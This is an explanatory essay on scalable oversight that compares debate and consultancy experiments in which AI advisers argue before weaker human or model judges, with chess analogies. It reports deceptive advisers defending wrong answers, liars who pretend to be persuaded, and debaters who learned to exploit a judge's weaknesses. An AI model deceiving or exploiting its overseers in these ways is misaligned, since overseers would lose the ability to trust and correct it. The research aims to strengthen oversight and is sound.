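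Another reader, rated about 1400, preferred the honest adviser both times because the deceptive ones had skipped obvious replies. Such omissions may suggest deception, but honest advisers also have to leave things out to keep their advice short enough to read. In the first position, the 1450 player had turned against the honest adviser because it left out a good move he had spotted.

### Two stronger advisers and a weaker judge

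In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have since compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The advisers were language models. They could read the story, but the judges could not. The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the text.

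| Judge | Without an adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 per cent | 78 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Language models | 48 per cent | 54 per cent | 76 per cent |

With two advisers, the human judges did nearly as well as people who had read the story, who were right 89 per cent of the time in earlier research.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with only language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone only when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

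In another test, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a sincere but fallible adviser would. A judge who heard only that adviser was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When a second adviser argued the other side, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

Human judges have done less well without a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, people read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per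 cent.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Some mistaken people may only have moved from a false belief to a guess. Confidence helped to identify the right answers. In a larger group that had read debates, the people who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards were right 75 per cent of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the group.

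When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### Why argument helps on some tasks and not on others

In the story experiment, an adviser could settle a dispute by quoting a sentence the judge had never seen. The judge could trust that the quote was real, so it counted as new evidence. In a logic problem, the judge already has all the evidence but lacks the ability to use it, so an adviser can help only by breaking the problem into steps small enough for the judge to check.

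The judge of a debate also has to check the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied code and logic problems in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model, when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the pairings where debate failed, judges verified much less when there was a critic and took its objections on trust. One independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

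Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge read the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered accuracy for two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. These figures come from one pair of advisers. The method seems a poor choice when one adviser may be hostile, because a liar can pretend to be persuaded or persuade the other adviser.

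Chess resembles the logic problems because the whole position is on the board. Two opposed advisers can help the club player if she can settle their dispute by playing out a short line. For example, Max could have checked the claim "After this capture, White takes your queen" in seconds. But if the dispute depends on who stands better after twelve moves, she can only compare two opinions, as Willis's readers had to.

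Debate also needs an adviser who really opposes the bad move. If both advisers are hostile, they can argue about which of two losing moves to play. A majority vote is useful when advisers make honest, independent mistakes, but in Deception Chess two of the three advisers were liars, so a vote could have favoured the losing move.

### How convincing the advice sounds

A player who can't check a line may judge it by how well the adviser explains it. That is weak evidence, and it gets weaker as advisers get better at persuading. Suppose good and bad advice are equally likely, and a clumsy adviser makes good moves sound convincing 80 per cent of the time and bad moves 40 per cent. A convincing explanation from this adviser raises the chance that the move is good from 50 to 67 per cent. A brilliant persuader might manage 95 and 90 per cent. A convincing explanation then raises the chance only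 to 51 per cent, so the player learns almost nothing from it about whether the move is good.

Khan and colleagues measured how an adviser's persuasiveness affects a judge's accuracy, using language models as both advisers and judge. They made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. The judge was right less often when a single adviser became more persuasive, but more often when two opposed advisers both did, because the side arguing for the correct answer gained more from the extra skill.

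That is a good reason to hear a second adviser, but the truth may not have the advantage in every setting. The judges in that experiment could rely on verified quotations. Carro and colleagues cite later work in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The club player is in a better position than most judges because she can check her clubmate's line, however well he explains it. Her own copy of Stockfish has no stake in the game. If it shows that the line loses a piece on move nine, she won't know whether he lied or made an honest mistake, but she doesn't need to know that to avoid the line on Saturday.
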